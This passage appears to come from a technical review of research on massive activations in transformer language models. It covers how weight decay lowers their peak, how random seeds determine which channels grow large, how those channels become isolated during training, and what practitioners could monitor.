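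Small heads are a poor way to shrink spikes. With 512 heads of size 8, perplexity is 6% higher than with the standard design, and the largest activation is still 1,205.

### Weight decay and the height of the peak

In October 2026, McClendon and colleagues took their 51-million-parameter model when its activations were near their peak and trained it for another 8,000 steps, with and without weight decay, using the same batches in the same order. The median activation kept rising without weight decay, but with weight decay it fell by 11% at a constant learning rate and by 18% when the learning rate followed its usual downward schedule. Weight decay therefore causes the decline in this model, and the falling learning rate adds to it.

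The result concerns the median, although the paper's title refers to massive activations. The largest activation was noisier, and at a constant learning rate it levelled off without falling.

In training runs with weight decay coefficients of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4, the largest activation peaked earlier and lower as the coefficient increased. The peak's height was roughly proportional to one over the square root of the coefficient, so quadrupling the coefficient roughly halved the peak.

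Their explanation is a balance between two forces on the weights that write the large channel. Let $w$ be those weights, $u$ the gradient after Adam has rescaled it, $\eta$ the learning rate and $\mu$ the weight decay coefficient. Each step changes $w$ by $-\eta(u + \mu w)$, so to a good approximation

$$\Delta\lVert w\rVert^2 \approx -2\eta\,\big(\langle w, u\rangle + \mu\lVert w\rVert^2\big)$$

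The weights stop growing when the gradient's outward push, $-\langle w,u\rangle/\lVert w\rVert$, equals the inward pull, $\mu\lVert w\rVert$. Suppose that the activation $m$ is proportional to $\lVert w\rVert$ and that the push weakens as $c/m$, where $c$ is a constant. Then

$$\frac{c}{m} \propto \mu\, m \quad\Rightarrow\quad m_{\text{peak}} \propto \frac{1}{\sqrt{\mu}}$$

McClendon and colleagues chose the form $c/m$ because it matches the measured heights, so those heights can't also confirm it. The growth of the weights before the peak is better support. If the push is $c/m$ and decay is still weak, $\lVert w\rVert^2$ increases by the same amount at every step, so $\lVert w\rVert$ should grow with the square root of time, as it did in their measurements.

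The balance explains why growth stops, but not why the activation later shrinks. With $\mu = 0.1$, the length of the writing weights rose from 10.8 to 11.5 during the decline, while the activation per unit of length fell from 4.2 to 3.2. McClendon and colleagues say they don't know why this ratio fell.

Adam's rescaling of gradients lets the large channels stay large despite weight decay. In Pythia-410M, the push from the rescaled gradients is above the decay coefficient on these channels and close to zero on randomly chosen ones. But the push is similar on channels that stay large to the end of training and channels that later collapse, so something else must determine which ones stay large.

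### Which channels become massive

The choice of channel seems to be an accident of the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random choices. In three runs of Pythia-410M with different seeds, McClendon and colleagues found these three largest channels at the sink token:

| Run | Largest channels |
|---|---|
| Original | 357, 130, 966 |
| Seed 1 | 110, 345, 27 |
| Seed 2 | 424, 584, 216 |

No channel appears twice across seeds, and the layer where the spikes first appear and the position of the sink token also vary. This is expected because nothing in the architecture distinguishes channel 357 from channel 358 before training. For the same reason, LLaMA2-7B's channels 1415 and 2533 have no special meaning.

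The extra runs come from *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which trained nine more versions of each of five Pythia models, up to 410 million parameters. Each seed changes both the initial weights and how documents are shuffled into batches, so comparing the runs can't show which of the two determines which channels develop massive activations.

The channels that carry the massive activations are settled early in training. In the original Pythia-410M run, the three channels that end up with the largest activations are the top three from about step 4,000, less than 3% of the way through training. The activation in the fourth-ranked channel later collapses. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest activation moves from channel 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stays from about step 5,000.

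Once a large channel exists, training maintains it. When McClendon and colleagues zeroed the weights that write the largest channel and resumed training, the channel grew back. They also warn that if individual channels are suppressed, the sink will re-form on others. The seed experiments they cite as confirmation don't confirm this, because those runs had different channels from the start and nobody suppressed any of them. They list what happens when a spike can't return to its channel among the questions they didn't test.

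### How the largest channels become isolated

A few channels become the largest early in training, but the gap between them and the next-largest channels takes much longer to develop. In Pythia-410M, the ratio of the largest entry to the median mostly settles by about step 10,000, while the size of this gap, called isolation, keeps increasing until the end of training.

Most of the change comes from the channels just below the top, which shrink one after another. The top three channels account for 55% of the sink token's squared length at step 16,000 and 99% by the end of training. The token's normalised vector therefore becomes almost zero outside those three channels only late in training. At step 16,000, several channels also still contribute to forming the sink. Removing any one of the top three lowers average attention to the first token by at most 0.015, but removing all three lowers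 it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects.

This is the main reason for caution about the controlled experiments, which all use the 51-million-parameter model. McClendon and colleagues trained it on about two billion tokens, compared with Pythia's 300 billion, and its channels still form a continuum. Its largest activation is also below the strict definition of massive, which requires a value above 100. The weight measurements above imply a value of about 45 at $\mu = 0.1$.

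The effect of weight decay is the finding most likely to carry over, because the seven-billion-parameter run without weight decay had a spike three times as large as usual. The claim that the largest channel is only one of many contributors is much less likely to carry over, because a fully trained Pythia model has very few other channels of similar size.

### What a practitioner could do with this

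The easiest way to use these findings is to monitor training. At each snapshot, a developer can record the largest activation, the median activation and the sink token's root mean square, and should keep them as separate numbers. A developer who wants to treat the spike channels differently, for example by storing them in higher precision, could probably identify them within the first few per cent of training, but would have to do so again for every new run.

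Weight decay can shrink spikes but can't eliminate them. If the square-root rule held for the seven-billion-parameter model, raising the coefficient from 0.1 to 0.4 would cut its largest activation from 3,818 to about 1,900. Getting it below 100 would require a coefficient almost 1,500 times the original, which no model could train with.

Changing weight decay also changes much else about the model. In *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity*, Han, Bordt and colleagues (2026) found that models pre-trained with more weight decay gained more from later fine-tuning. They also found that weight decay affected the attention matrices and overfitting. So if a model with stronger decay is better, its smaller activations may not have contributed to the improvement.

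Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues suggest delaying the peak until after training ends, to make the finished model easier to run in low precision. But their formula implies that a delay could leave the finished model with larger activations. In the earlier example, the layer that peaks at step 47,000 has fallen to $K + 0.59A$ by step 143,000, while the layer with the delayed peak is at $K + 0.92A$. A delay helps only if it is long enough that the rise has barely begun when training ends.

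Neither group has shown that changing these curves improves training. Gallego-Feliciano and colleagues trained no models, and say that the link between the timing of the peak and training efficiency needs more work. McClendon and colleagues changed the curve, but they measured the effect on the activations, not whether the model improved. Designs such as gated attention and output normalisation reduce spikes and improve training, but they change much more than the curve.

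A first check on stability could use the existing public snapshots, without any new training. Van der Wal and colleagues found loss spikes and unusually poor final scores in two of the ten Pythia-410M runs, and the weight statistics of those two runs diverged from the others' long before the scores fell. McClendon and colleagues compared seeds for this model using three of the other eight runs. Anyone could measure whether massive activations grew differently in the two bad runs before the loss spiked. Two failures are too few to prove a link, but if the activations looked normal until the spike, they would be of little use as an early warning.
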